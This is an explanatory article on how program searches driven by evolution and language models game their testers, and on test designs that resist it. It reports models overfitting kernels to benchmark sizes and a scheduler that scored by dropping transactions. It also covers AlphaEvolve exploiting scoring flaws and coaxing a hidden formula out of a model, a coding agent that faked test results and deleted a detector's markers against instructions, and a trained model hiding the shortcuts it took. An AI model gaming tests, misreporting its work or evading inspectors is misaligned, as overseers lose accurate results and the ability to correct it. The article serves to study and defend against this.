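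The two kernels in the table with wrong output failed for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for two kinds of arithmetic and made a tiny error in a constant for the one the tests didn't use. This looks like an ordinary bug that the tests couldn't catch. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the original in the tests and 27.2 times as fast in the held-out configuration. In the other kernel, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate versions for the three tested sizes, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and sent every other size, including the held-out problem's 24 dimensions, to the version for 32.

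Overfitting was subtler. In one task, the kernel adds points into thousands of buckets. The test data spread the points evenly, but the held-out data put about 38% of them into a single bucket. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one worker, so the whole job had to wait for the worker with the busiest bucket, and the speedup fell from 6.87 times on the tests to 1.02 times on the held-out data. In another task, a simulation of magnetism, a kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 ran at only 0.96 times the original's speed on both of the larger grids. It still scored 1.13, the geometric mean of its speedups on the three grids, so it must have been about 1.57 times as fast as the original on the smallest one.

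The two harmless cases were real improvements that could not show up in the test results. In one, the original kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit in the held-out configuration, and so did the new one.

### What happened when Gallego removed the leaked details

Three of the task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. For example, one gave the possible values of a number as "3329 or 8380417". The tests used the first value and the held-out test used the second, and GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each. Its kernel passed, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle a third value.

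Gallego then ran new searches on these three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once without the revealing details. With the details, four of the nine final kernels contained special code for the held-out configuration. Without them, none of the four corresponding searches produced such code. In another search without the details, GPT-5.5 prepared for a held-out size that is a well-known standard, but it tuned its code for every size, so the gain was genuine.

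The leak had less effect on the pass rate. Seven of nine kernels passed with the details and eight of nine without them. All the changes came from the task with the two numbers:

| Model | Held-out speed with the details, relative to the original | Held-out speed without the details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

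Gallego takes the GPT-5.5 result as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. That is plausible, but the other two models moved in the opposite direction, and each entry comes from a single run, so chance could explain all three changes. The disappearance of the special code is stronger evidence because it happened in all four cases.

### What the 30% includes

The rate of gaming in this experiment depends on what counts as gaming. Kernels that were tuned to the tested configurations or broken outside them make up 11 of the 53 gains, or 21%. Adding the four that used leaked details raises the rate to 28%, and also adding the three that overfitted raises it to 34%. Under the 5% threshold, some gains count as transfers even though they shrank greatly. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's gain on the bucket task fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times.

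Whether such kernels are failures depends on the intended ability. Programmers often write fast code for the common case, and the sumcheck kernel would suit someone who only needs d = 2. It fails here because the task description required more than d = 2.

Gallego ran everything on one type of chip, with one search for each combination of task and model. Even if the 53 gains were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. He repeated three of the searches with Claude Opus 4.7. One again found a genuine gain. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that was slower on the held-out test, this time without a branch on d. In the third, the gain did not recur. The details of a failure therefore vary from run to run, although some tasks seem prone to repeated failure.

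The causes are also partly a matter of judgement. A language model assigned them using written rules, and a second model, which could not see the first one's decisions, agreed on the cause in 15 of 21 cases. The two models agreed in 18 of 21 cases on whether a kernel was gamed or harmless.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

Oved and colleagues found a much cruder exploit in one of their scheduling tasks. A program has to order database transactions so that the whole batch finishes as early as possible. The tester uses three batches of 100 transactions and calculates

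score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

It also checks that the returned schedule is valid, but only for the transactions on the list. It never checks whether any are missing. The best programs from 40 runs of each system used this gap to different degrees:

| System | Best score | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
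| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

The AdaEvolve program scheduled one transaction from each batch and ignored the other 99, which gave it more than four times any earlier score. GenProg's sorting program used the same idea by always returning an empty list.

The OpenEvolve program left out about 45 transactions in one batch and completed the other two batches. It is more worrying in practice than a program whose score attracts attention, because its score, 13% above EvoX's, looks like a reasonable improvement.

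Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction scheduler. The chance of seeing it would have been 5% in a study with one run and about 15% in a study with three. But two such runs are enough to distort an average. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, the highest of the three systems. If both exploiting programs scored about 21,000, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

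Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their main results so that the figures would be comparable with earlier work, which used the same tester. Earlier scores on this task may therefore include schedules with missing transactions, but readers can't tell from the score alone.

### Contest programs on private tests

Programming contest organisers often keep a private set of test cases for the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues used such cases to check the EvoTrace runs on ten past contests from the Japanese site AtCoder. They took the programs that had raised the public score during each run and rescored them on the private cases.

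In the paper's summary count, 30 results could be compared. The private score improved in 9, got worse in 9 and did not change in 12. A more detailed table in the paper lists 35 results with the same 9 declines, so the share that got worse is either 30% or 26%.

Most of the declines were small. Six of the nine programs lost fewer than 70 rating points, and two of those lost only 1 and 3 points, which could easily be noise. The other three lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The gains varied just as much. On one contest, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score rose.

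Whether programs did worse on the private cases depended more on the contest than on the search system. In one contest, three of the four systems produced programs that did worse, and in several others none did. Pelleriti and colleagues call the declines overfitting. They did not report checking each program for a trick, so these figures measure how often a public gain failed to carry over to the private cases and can't show how often a program gamed the test.

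### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

Mathematics should be safer for this kind of search, since anyone can check a finished construction. In 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8.

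One of the improvements was to the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had not found a set of that size in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the mathematicians advised it to look for nearly symmetrical patterns with most points near the edge.

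A suspicious result also turned out to be right. AlphaEvolve's answer for an inequality about the roots of polynomials contradicted what the mathematicians believed was the complete solution. They had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem, and another mathematician later proved the two corrected inequalities.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring programs. Many of these flaws came from approximation. A computer can't check a condition at infinitely many points or compare two distances exactly, so a scoring program checks a sample of points or allows a small error.

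In one example, the mathematicians wanted to know the smallest possible density of triangles in a network for each possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The tester joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better. But the true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below it.

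As an invented example, suppose the true curve passes through heights of 0, 3 and 4 at positions 0, 1 and 2. The area under straight lines joining all three points is 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, but without the middle point it is 4. AlphaEvolve arranged its points to cut off as much of the arcs as possible, and so scored better than the true optimum. The mathematicians noticed because they knew the correct curve. They replaced the straight lines with a boundary that can never fall below the true curve, so leaving out a point could no longer improve the score. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct solution.

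The polygon problem had a similar weakness. It asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Tao, in *math discovery at scale*, calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding exploits and gives this problem as an example. He says such exploits relied on degenerate shapes or on scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers. The final tester therefore penalised polygons whose corners were very close together. With this penalty, AlphaEvolve did not find a polygon that met the condition.

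Evolved programs also found an exploit that did not rely on numerical error, in a game where they had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. The programs evolved questions that led the model to reveal the answer anyway. When asked whether the function was periodic, for instance, the model might begin its reply by writing out the formula. The mathematicians stopped the leak by allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers, but the model often answered incorrectly.

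Another case, similar to Gallego's kernels, involved covering an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one square free in every row and column. AlphaEvolve was prompted for a method that works for every n, but the tester used only perfect squares such as 36. The resulting program found the best possible tiling for all the perfect squares but was inconsistent for other values of n.

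The study doesn't report in how many of the 67 problems AlphaEvolve exploited the tester. The loopholes took up the mathematicians' time, but they give little reason to doubt the 23 improvements, since most of these are constructions that other people can verify without trusting the scoring program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Outside mathematics, a candidate can sometimes change part of the system that measures it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, each candidate is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands and edit software. The agents also act as the builder, because they edit their own code:

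1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. A language model reads records of the agent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The tester runs the new agent on programming tasks. The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so any gain has to come from the program around it. For example, the agents evolved better editing tools and began to produce several solutions and choose among them. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over when the researchers gave the evolved agents a different language model.

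The gaming happened in a separate experiment. Some agents had claimed to run tests they never ran and had made up the results, so the researchers started a search that rewarded agents for avoiding this. Their detector relied on markers in the agents' records. One agent removed the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The detector then found nothing wrong and gave the agent a perfect score, although the problem remained.

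This resembles the GenProg case in which a program deleted the files with the correct answers. In both cases, the tester depended on something the candidate could alter. Zhang and colleagues could trace what had happened because the system records every change. We can't tell from a single episode how often this happens, and the episode doesn't directly affect the programming results, which came from other tests.

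### Sakana AI's kernel system

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia processors. The company reported that some kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions. Other programmers soon ran the published code and could not reproduce some of the largest gains. One kernel was slower than the standard version.

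Sakana AI then confirmed that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. The company apologised, strengthened the tester and revised its claims.

A hundredfold gain over widely used software deserved the same suspicion as Robert Feldt's nearly perfect aircraft programs. Outsiders found the error quickly because Sakana AI had published the kernels. They checked the most extreme claims first, so the episode can't show what share of the kernels was affected.

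### Does gaming require intent?

Selection can produce gaming without any intent, as it did with GenProg's random changes. Unlike GenProg, a language model can read the task description and work out what the tester will measure.

Some of the models in Gallego's experiment referred to the benchmark when explaining their shortcuts. When Claude Opus 4.7 added the shortcut for d = 2, it described that value as "the benchmark case". GPT-5.5 explained a shortcut for one grid size by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". In other cases there was no sign of a plan to game the test. Over ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 never mentioned the held-out version of the multiplication task, on which its kernel later ran at a third of the original speed.

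These statements show that a model sometimes knew it was writing for the benchmark, but not that it intended to deceive anyone. The models had instructions to write a better kernel and an exact description of how the tester calculated the score, and they explained their shortcuts openly in their answers. A programmer with the same instructions might have done the same and considered it good work.

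Gallego's experiment doesn't quite establish his conclusion that selection pressure alone produces the gaming, because every search combined selection with a model that could see the test configurations. To separate the two, he would need to give the same prompts to the same models without selecting the winners, and count how many kernels contain such shortcuts. The searches with and without leaked details also suggest that the builder's knowledge contributes. Selection worked the same way in both, but all four cases of special code for a leaked configuration disappeared once the task description no longer revealed it. The one new case involved a standard size that GPT-5.5 could know from elsewhere.

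The agent that removed the markers is harder to judge. It acted against an explicit instruction, which random mutation could not have understood. But the change alone doesn't show whether the agent meant to fool the detector or removed the code for some other reason.

Intent makes no difference to whether a score is valid, since the scheduler that skips 99 transactions is useless however it arose. Intent matters more for predicting what will happen next. A builder that understands the tester may find a loophole within a few rounds, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the sumcheck shortcut in its fourth round, whereas a random builder has to find one by chance.

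### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these studies into one overall rate, but their figures count different things:

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego | gains that did not transfer to a new configuration | 16 of 53 |
| Oved and colleagues | AdaEvolve runs that ended with the one-transaction scheduler | 2 of 40 |
| Pelleriti and colleagues | results that got worse on private test cases | 9 of 30 |

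The combined total, 27 of 123 or 22%, has no useful meaning because the counts cover different things. Gallego's 16 include two harmless cases and leave out the four kernels that used leaked details. The 2 of 40 covers only the most extreme form of one exploit, and the 9 of 30 includes a program that lost only one rating point.

The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. The two one-transaction schedulers make up 5% of AdaEvolve's runs on that task, 1.7% of all 120 runs on the task, and 0.3% of the 600 runs in the study. None of these percentages includes the programs that left out fewer transactions.

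Researchers also find only the gaming they look for. Gallego inspected every failure, whereas the mathematicians closed loopholes as they came across them and kept no count. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models in mathematics are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Underreporting affects any estimate of gaming too, because researchers rarely publish how many earlier versions of the tester the search had broken.

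The rates depend mostly on the tests. In Gallego's experiment, all three models' kernels for one elliptic-curve task kept nearly their full gains in the held-out configuration. On the sumcheck task, two of the three models' kernels ended up slower than the original. A benchmark with more tasks like the elliptic-curve one would therefore have a lower failure rate, even with the same models and the same search.

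## Which test designs hold up under selection?

Better tests can lower these failure rates. But selection acts on every part of a test, including its safeguards, so each safeguard can fail in its own way.

### Gates and penalties

The scheduler that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions won because its tester never checked whether any were missing. Suppose the designers add this check. They could use it as a *gate*, so that a schedule with any missing transaction fails outright, or as a *penalty* of w points for each missing transaction:

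score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total time) − w × missing transactions

The table compares a complete schedule with the two incomplete ones that the searches found. It also includes an empty schedule, which would take no time if the tester accepted it.

| Missing transactions | No penalty | w = 10 | w = 20 | w = 100 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 4,386 | 4,386 | 4,386 | 4,386 | 4,386 |
| about 45 | 4,973 | 4,523 | 4,073 | 473 | fails |
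| 297 | 21,277 | 18,307 | 15,337 | −8,423 | fails |
| 300 (empty) | 1,000,000 | 997,000 | 994,000 | 970,000 | fails |

With w = 10, every incomplete schedule still scores better than the complete one. A weight of 20 is enough to defeat the mildest cheat, and 100 defeats both of the real ones, but the empty schedule keeps winning until w reaches about 3,320. The right weight depends on the most a candidate can gain by breaking the rule. Designers usually don't know this amount, and they don't need to know it to use the gate.

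Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, recommends a correctness gate, which it calls "the primary defense against the agent gaming your metric". Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may score higher by ignoring a penalty. It suggests raising the penalty's weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the task description that solutions that ignore the penalty are invalid whatever their score.

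However, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for passing four of five tests, and prefers penalties even when a candidate breaks a hard limit. This is because the search can't use a pass-or-fail result to tell a nearly correct program from a hopeless one, which was one of GenProg's difficulties.

The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as no failing program can outscore a correct one. The kernel system with the MAP-Elites grid worked this way, since wrong output scored 0.1 and correct kernels scored at least 0.5. A designer could give a failing program 0.4 times the share of tests it passes, and count speed only when it passes them all. Google Cloud also suggests a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for failures. This keeps failing programs below correct ones if it replaces the program's score, but subtracting 100,000 would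 still leave the empty schedule with 900,000.

A gate stops only the failures that it tests for. GenProg's wrong patches passed every test, and some of Sakana AI's kernels avoided the correctness check altogether. Google Cloud therefore lists several further precautions:

- Reject programs that contain commands for reaching the operating system or inspecting other code.
- Confirm that the code outside the marked block has not changed.
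- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds, because it may contain the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.

These checks take little compute, but each is designed to catch a known trick, and some catch it only part of the time. For example, some of Ofria's organisms randomly perform a task half of the time, and comparing two runs would expose only half of such programs.

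### Held-out cases that a model cannot guess

A held-out test can catch programs that work only on the cases the gate checks. Gallego used the failures in his kernel searches to draw up six rules for designing such tests. The most important is that the builder must not be able to guess the held-out case.

Removing leaked details from the task description is necessary but not always enough, because a language model has also learned public standards in training. If the held-out case is a common cryptographic setting, a kernel may contain special code for it without any leak, and the test then measures the model's recall of the standard.

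Three kinds of held-out case worked well in Gallego's experiment: differently distributed input data, heavier use of the same code, and arithmetic that the search had never run. He recommends held-out problem sizes that don't fit the usual pattern. GPT-5.5's kernel for simulating magnetism had special code for grids of 256, 1,024 and 2,048. The held-out grid was 1,536, which is not a power of two, and the kernel ran at 0.88 times the original speed on it. Special code might have covered a more obvious size.

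The held-out test also has to measure speed, as well as correctness. Only 2 of the 16 kernels whose gains did not transfer gave wrong output, so a test of correctness alone would have passed the other 14. Those 14 include all nine kernels that were tuned to the tested configurations, eight of which were slower than the original on the held-out case. In the worst of them, GPT-5.5 wrote a fast Fourier transform for the tested size and a much slower general method for other sizes. That kernel ran at 2.95 times the original's speed in the tests but only 0.23 times on the held-out size.

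Written rules are a poor substitute for such measurements. For example, the sumcheck kernel with the shortcut for d = 2 obeyed every rule in its task description. Gallego recommends an automatic search for branches that depend on the test configuration. This search flagged every winner that contained such a branch, but it misses faults like the multiplication kernel's slowdown and Gemini's wrong constant, which was off by 5 parts in 8.6 billion.

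Candidates must also be unable to look up the test cases or their answers. NIST, the US standards institute, described two failures of this kind in December 2025. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Users of a version of SWE-bench found agents reading about later versions of the software in the project's history.

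Gallego ran a controlled experiment only on the effect of leaks. His other rules come from examining individual failures on one type of chip, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much each precaution helps.

### Limiting what each answer reveals

Gallego ran each held-out test once, after the search had finished. If he had repeated the searches until the held-out results looked good, the held-out cases would have become part of the search. The same problem occurs when designers use held-out scores to choose the best of many runs.

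In searches for machine learning models, candidates can also get lucky if the tester scores each one on a different random sample of examples. AIRA₂, a 2026 system of agents that build such models, instead divides the data once, scores every candidate on the same examples and hides the answers from the agents. An easy set of examples then helps all the candidates, and none can train on the answers. Selection can still fit candidates to those examples over time, so the final check needs examples that the search never used.

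Two methods from 2015 reduce this kind of overfitting by limiting what the builder learns from hidden data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, which works as follows:

1. The tester scores a candidate on the training data, which the builder can see, and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, the tester returns only the training score. The builder learns that there is no large gap and nothing else about the hidden data.
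3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester returns the hidden score with some random noise added. This uses up part of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the designers need new hidden data.

With a reusable holdout, the tester reports a candidate's training score unless it differs from the hidden score by more than a threshold. If the threshold is 4 points, the tester reports 90% for a candidate that scores 90% on the training data and 89% on the hidden data. For one that scores 95% and 80%, the tester reports a figure near 80%, which exposes the overfitting. The tester also adds noise to the threshold so that the builder cannot work out the hidden score from borderline cases. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier could be right more than half the time, repeated use of an ordinary holdout produced apparent accuracies above 60%. The reusable holdout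 showed that the classifiers were no better than chance.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* for machine learning competitions. It displays the best score so far and changes it only when a new candidate beats it by more than a set step. It then rounds the new score to the nearest step. If the best score is 80% and the step is 1 point, a score of 80.6% leaves the display at 80%, while a score of 82.3% changes it to 82%.

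Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designers want 95% confidence that no score is more than 0.1 too high. By the counting argument behind Gallego's limit, they need about 35,000 test cases if each candidate gets an unrestricted yes-or-no comparison. With a Ladder step of 0.05, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times. Nearly all the answers then repeat the previous one and reveal little, so by the same argument about 5,100 cases are enough.

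The drawback is that small improvements do not show up in the score. A search that advances by 1% at a time would get no credit from a Ladder with a 5% step until one candidate had accumulated several improvements, and selection would not favor the candidates that were partway there. Both methods also assume that the hidden cases are a random sample of the ones that matter, so they do not protect against a score that measures the wrong thing. Gallego cites both but did not try them in his searches.

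### Proof as the tester

Even a well-hidden test covers only some of the possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. The program Lean checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used Lean to test programs for future quantum computers. Most of these programs are too large for today's computers to simulate, so ordinary test cases are not an option. The Google DeepMind system works as follows:

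1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It states what the program must do and how to calculate its cost, and it leaves blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs.
2. Teams of language-model agents fill in the blanks.
3. A separate verifier checks the proofs. It also confirms that the agents have not altered the theorems or definitions, or used axioms that the researchers did not allow.
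4. Verified programs go into a shared wiki, and new teams can start from the best one.

This system repeatedly builds on the candidate with the best score, but it differs from a standard evolutionary loop because its agents plan their own work and discuss ideas with other teams. For most tasks, the score is based on the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that is resource-intensive on machines with error correction.

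| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | over 108 million | 370,000 | over 290 times |
| Simulating how fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Simulating a light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Finding the energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

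Formal proof contributed least to the largest cost reduction, which was on the arcsine task. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate in seconds, and relied on numerical tests to reduce the cost to 415,000. They then switched to Lean and a wider set of operations, which lowered the cost by another 11%. Proof was essential for the other three tasks, where nobody could have tested the programs by running them.

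A proof shows only that a program meets the specification, and the specification may be wrong. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, illustrates this. Suppose the specification is:

```
for every list L, the numbers in sort(L) are in increasing order
```

If a specification only requires the output to be in order, a faulty sorting program that returns an empty list has a short, valid proof, because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. The specification must also state that sort(L) contains the same numbers as L.

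Shirobokov and colleagues encountered this problem when some candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a type of operation on three qubits. These candidates lowered the recorded count without improving the program. The verifier could not have detected such loopholes because the proofs were correct. Researchers and agent teams closed them by revising the specifications.

The scoring formula also only approximates what people want. A program with 100 qubits and 10,000 T gates gets the same score as one with 1,000 qubits and 1,000 T gates, but an early machine with 500 qubits could run only the first. A specification can also be too strict. To match the earlier method, the specification for the chemical reaction required correct results even for physically impossible starting states, which may have ruled out programs with better scores.

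With formal proof, people check one specification before the search begins instead of checking every winning program. This saves a lot of work, but only when someone can define the goal mathematically, and a picture of a bee has no such definition. For a kernel, a proof could establish that the output is correct, but someone would still need to measure the kernel's speed on a particular chip.

### Are simpler programs more trustworthy?

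When designers can't write a specification, a program's form may give some indication of whether it has the intended ability. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, using tasks that give the builder only example inputs and outputs. In one task, the hidden rule is to split a number into its prime factors, so 12 gives 2, 2, 3 and 30 gives 2, 3, 5. A program could also fit the examples by storing the answers.

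Their system, DIO-Agent, uses a language model to search for a program and reveals the examples in stages, easiest first. The model is instructed to try simple changes first and to add conditions or loops only when necessary. The score is the share of visible examples the program gets right, minus small penalties for complexity and for copying examples into the code. A task counts as solved only if the final program passes all the held-out examples.

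Dong and colleagues recorded how the complexity of the best program changed from stage to stage in 115 runs:

| Change in complexity | Runs | Passed the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept falling | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Stayed about the same | 37 | 31 (84%) |
| Rose, then fell | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| Kept rising | 34 | 9 (26%) |
| Other patterns | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Harder tasks need longer programs and have lower success rates, which could explain part of this pattern. Dong and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in a larger set of runs, using other methods' results on the same tasks. Programs that kept getting simpler still succeeded about 21 percentage points more often than expected, and those that kept growing succeeded about 23 points less often.

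Program length also helped distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Of the 42 runs that failed the held-out test, 36 had a perfect score on the visible examples. Their programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful runs. A program has probably added special cases if it grows with every new batch of examples, and replaced them with a rule if it shrinks.

The signal is weaker for some kinds of task. Failed geometry programs that fitted all the visible examples averaged only 247 characters, about the same as successful programs overall. All these programs came from a search that already penalised complexity, so the pattern may differ in other systems. The instruction to try simple changes first seemed to help, as the average success rate fell from 58.6% to 53.8% without it.

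Simplicity is more useful as a warning sign than as a goal, because a program can be simple by doing less than it should, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. Designers who heavily reward brevity encourage this kind of failure.

### A second model as inspector

Language models can also check for cheating directly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that does this. After the tester scores a candidate, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates it flags cannot become parents.

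Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on fitting 26 circles into a square, with two runs for each setup and the same token budget for every run. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker of the two models used as builders. In some setups, the builder could also search a database of earlier attempts. For the runs without an inspector, the table gives the best score after they removed every score above 3.

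| Builder | Access to earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best score with inspector | Best score without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the inspector, GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above 10 billion, which no real packing could reach. The inspector kept such programs out of the results. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improved the search with this model, but when the impossible scores are excluded, the best score was equal or lower with the inspector in all four comparisons. One reason is that inspection used tokens that could have gone toward generating new candidates. With GPT-5.2-codex, the runs with inspection produced about a quarter fewer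 candidates.

A check that needs much less computation would also have stopped the largest exploits. If the radii of 26 circles add up to more than 2.88, their total area is greater than that of the square, so the tester could reject any higher score. An inspector is more useful for exploits that this rule can't catch, such as circles that overlap very slightly and score 2.64.

Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many cheats the inspector missed. The 0% for the weaker builder could mean that it never cheated or that the inspector, which was the same model, didn't recognise its tricks. They interpret the difference between the two builders as evidence that more capable models cheat more. Two models on one task can't establish that, but NIST cites a study in which more capable models also generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible tasks.

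Inspection is also difficult because whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on what the designers wanted, so an inspector has to know the test's purpose as well as its written rules. The two language models that judged Gallego's kernels sometimes disagreed, even with written criteria.

### Selection for cheats that pass inspection

An inspector that affects selection becomes part of the test, and candidates can game it like any other part. Suppose a population contains 100 cheating programs: 95 are plain and 5 happen to look like honest code. The inspector catches 95% of the plain cheats and 20% of the disguised ones. After each inspection, the surviving cheats multiply until there are 100 again, and the copies inherit their parents' features.

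| Round | Disguised cheats before inspection | Cheats caught | Disguised share of the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 100 | 91% | 46% |
| 2 | 46 of 100 | 61% | 93% |
| 3 | 93 of 100 | 25% | over 99% |

The inspector's standards don't change, but it catches fewer cheats in each round because selection has removed the ones it can detect. Someone who saw only the number of flagged programs might conclude that cheating was disappearing.

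Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade his test for fast copiers in this way, and the language-model coding agent that deleted its detector's markers is a similar case. Neither case shows how quickly candidates would come to evade an inspector like Vesper's, and Ishibashi and colleagues did not report whether the missed cheats became harder to detect during their runs.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a related effect in a Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but that did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

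This was reinforcement learning, which changed the weights of a single model, so the penalty could directly make the model less likely to write about shortcuts. In Vesper, the builder's weights stay fixed, and the inspector affects only which programs become parents. The effect could therefore be weaker, although a builder that can read the records of earlier attempts might learn from them which attempts the inspector rejected.

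Designers can treat a flagged program as evidence of a fault in the tester. If they repair the fault, the exploit no longer earns a high score, however well a program disguises it. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve did this when they replaced the straight lines in their scoring program. Designers can also keep a different inspector out of the selection process and have it read a sample of the winners. If the first inspector flags fewer programs over time but the second does not, the search is probably producing exploits that the first one misses.

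## Can the tester improve along with the builder?

Designers can repair a tester only after they notice its flaws. A tester that never changes also limits how far a search can go. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents that rewrite their own code slow down or stall once they have learned everything the test can distinguish.

*Co-evolution* changes the test during the search. The test cases form a second population, and a test case scores well if it exposes a weakness in the candidates. Pagie and Mitchell define co-evolutionary search as search in which a candidate's fitness depends on other evolving individuals instead of a fixed evaluation function.

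### Hillis's sorting networks

In the classic example, *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Hillis looked for short sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed series of comparisons. Each comparison takes two positions and swaps their numbers if the larger one comes first. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, the network turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3.

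A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. With three positions there are eight such lists, and the faulty network above sorts all of them except 1, 1, 0. Hillis worked with 16 positions, which gives 65,536 lists. The best human design for 16 positions used 65 comparisons in 1962. A 1969 design used 60, and that was still the record in 1990.

His first search did not evolve the tests. It held 65,536 networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, and all started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known designs also use. Each network was scored by the fraction of a random sample of lists that it sorted. The better half survived and bred with neighbours. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons.

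Hillis saw that a few good networks took over the grid early, and then almost any change made them worse. He also saw that most of the lists had become too easy, so the scores gave little information about which networks were better.

He then added a population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 lists, to the same grid. A network's score depended on how many lists it sorted from the group at its location, and the group's score was the number the network failed to sort. The best network from this search had 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

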